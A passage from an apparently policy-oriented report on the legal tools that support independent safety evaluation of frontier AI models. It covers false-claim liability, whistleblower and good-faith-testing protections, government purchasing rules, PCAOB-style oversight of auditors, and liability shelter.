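Even so, an evaluator can use the accord in negotiations. A signatory has publicly accepted that an outsider should report to independent directors, so refusing to name a director in the contract would look odd. The parties can also add the missing deadline to the contract.

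Binding federal rules seemed unlikely in the short term. MLex (2026) described federal legislation as stalled in September and expected other states to follow California in 2027.

### Liability for false claims

Laws that never mention a release can still make a private agreement harder to ignore. The simplest of them punish false statements.

The Illinois act prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. California's frontier AI law contains a similar rule. A developer could honestly believe that its safeguards held, but once it has received an evaluator's written report describing how they failed, it will struggle to defend that claim as reasonable. Evaluators therefore have good reason to put serious findings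 in writing before the release date and to keep proof of delivery.

Older laws may apply more broadly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims to consumers. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. Safety claims are harder to disprove than accuracy rates, but the case shows how an outside test can supply the evidence. Investors can also sue over false statements that affect a company's share price, and the sums they seek can be far larger than a $1 million fine.

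These laws deter false claims, but a developer that says nothing about an evaluation usually has less to fear than one that describes it badly, and its lawyers may advise it to say less. The engagement agreement should therefore require the developer to disclose that the evaluation took place. It should also let the evaluator publicly correct any description of its work, such as a system card that mentions "extensive external testing" when the evaluator had four days and declined to draw a conclusion.

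### Whistleblower protection

Illinois forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or enforcing contracts that would prevent such reports. The protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover an outside evaluator's staff, who do the same kind of work but are not the developer's employees.

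AB 1405 protects people who work for auditors, but only when they report that the auditor has broken the registry's rules. Neither law clearly covers an evaluator's employee who wants to warn the state about a developer's model. A federal trade secrets statute protects individuals who disclose a secret in confidence to an official in order to report a suspected violation of law, but releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law.

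European protection is broader. The EU's whistleblower directive extends to people who work for a company's contractors, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. An American agreement can come close to this by allowing urgent warnings to a named government body, as the model publication clause does. This removes the threat of a lawsuit for breach of confidence, but the developer can still choose another evaluator next year.

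### Protection for good-faith testing

A contract gives evaluators permission to attack a model. Without one, researchers may face a suspended account or a lawsuit, because developers' terms of use often ban attempts to get around safeguards. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research, but this policy does not prevent companies from suing. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice on biology.

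Signatories to the EU Code of Practice agree not to take legal action against independent evaluators who test a model and meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data, endangering the public or using their findings as threats. A signatory's disclosure procedure may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The Code also asks signatories to give some outside evaluators free access to a model for research after its release, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

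This also matters to contracted evaluators, because someone else may find what they left out. In the invented case, softening a finding had a lower expected cost than reporting it frankly when the chance of exposure was 5%. If protected outsiders raised that chance to 15%, the expected cost of softening would be $0.75 million, compared with $0.6 million for a frank report. The outsiders would need the skill to find the hazard, and they would rarely get to test versions without safeguards.

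Protection should have limits, since an attacker can also claim to be a researcher. A rule that covers only people who report a flaw privately first and stop once they have proved it would exclude most attackers.

### Public purchasing

A government can require audits of its suppliers without passing a law that applies to everyone. Under the American government's FedRAMP programme, for example, a company that wants to sell cloud services to federal agencies has usually had to hire an accredited assessor to check its security. The supplier chooses and pays the assessor, so the assessor still has an incentive to please the supplier, but agencies read the results and can refuse to buy.

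A contract for AI models could go further by requiring an evaluation of the version on sale, having the report sent directly to the agency, and withholding payment while a hold is in force. Governments are well placed to insist on these terms because they are large customers, though a developer that earns most of its revenue elsewhere could give up the sale.

Government purchasing also brings a much stronger penalty for lying. Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly deceives the government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. If a developer won a $200 million contract with a false statement about its audit, and a court counted the whole price as the loss, the developer would owe $600 million. Private individuals can bring these cases and keep part of the money. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle claims that it had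 misrepresented its cybersecurity, and the former employee who sued received $2.61 million. The act also protects contractors against retaliation, so it may help an evaluator's staff where the Illinois act does not. A court must find that the lie mattered to the government's decision to pay, which would be easier to prove if the contract explicitly required an audit.

The main risk is that an administration will use the requirement to favour a supplier or demand tests that reflect its politics. The purchasing rule should therefore name the hazards and leave the choice of evaluator to someone outside the department making the purchase.

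### Supervising the auditors

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Auditors of listed companies must register with the board, which sets standards, inspects a sample of each firm's audits and can fine or ban firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Most of its funding comes from compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers, so they cannot withhold money after an unwelcome inspection. Audited companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Congress gave both tasks to independent directors instead of managers.

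There is some evidence that inspections improve audits. Some countries allowed the PCAOB to inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016). Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. The countries that refused may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial.

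Inspections have not made audits reliable. In 2023, the PCAOB's staff found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits they reviewed. The staff pick many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the rate across all audits. The board has also had trouble with close ties to the firms it inspects. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

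California's registry has only part of this structure. The state can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a complaint and can remove it from the registry. But a developer satisfied with a lenient auditor has no reason to complain, and the public rarely sees enough to know that something is wrong. Routine inspections would not depend on complaints. Inspectors could review the documents behind an auditor's results, which AB 1405 requires auditors to keep for ten years.

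An inspector of AI evaluations could read the evaluators' files and also re-run some of their tests on a preserved model. But it would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the evaluators, and there are no settled standards for it to enforce. A small body that began by publishing common faults, and fined firms only for dishonesty, would be more realistic than a full copy of the PCAOB. Until such a body exists, an engagement agreement can let a second evaluator inspect the first one's records, which the confidentiality clause may otherwise forbid.

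### Checklists and shelter from liability

Critics of audit laws worry that developers will buy a certificate and change nothing. The Illinois act is open to this because the auditor measures the company mainly against its own promises. A developer can pass easily by promising little, but can be fined if it promises to hold back a release and breaks that promise. The act lists subjects that a framework must address, such as thresholds, mitigations and internal use, but sets no minimum standard for most of them, so lawyers will tend to recommend vague wording. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, which leaves room for criticism, but developers will quote the phrase "substantially complied" in their press releases.

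A legislature could reduce the problem by setting a few minimum conditions for every framework, such as requiring the developer to respond in writing to each serious outside finding before release. This would add little work for a careful developer, and an auditor could check compliance without settling any scientific dispute.

The other common objection is that an audit will protect the company from lawsuits by people it harms. An early version of SB 813 would have provided considerable protection of this kind. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. An injured person would have needed evidence to rebut that presumption, usually without access to the developer's records. Because developers could choose their certifier, they might have gained this generous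 protection by passing a lenient check.

The final law dropped this presumption. An audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court that it sought outside advice, and the victim can argue that the audit was narrow or that the developer ignored it. This is a sensible compromise, though a jury might give an impressive certificate more weight than it deserves.

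Removing the legal protection creates the opposite risk. If a lawyer for an injured customer can obtain an evaluator's warning and read it out in court, a developer may prefer not to commission the evaluation, or may hire the evaluator through its own law firm and claim that the report is confidential legal advice. Courts do not always accept such claims, but a dispute over one could keep a report secret for years. An evaluator should refuse to be hired this way for release testing, and the agreement should state that neither side will treat the findings as legal advice.
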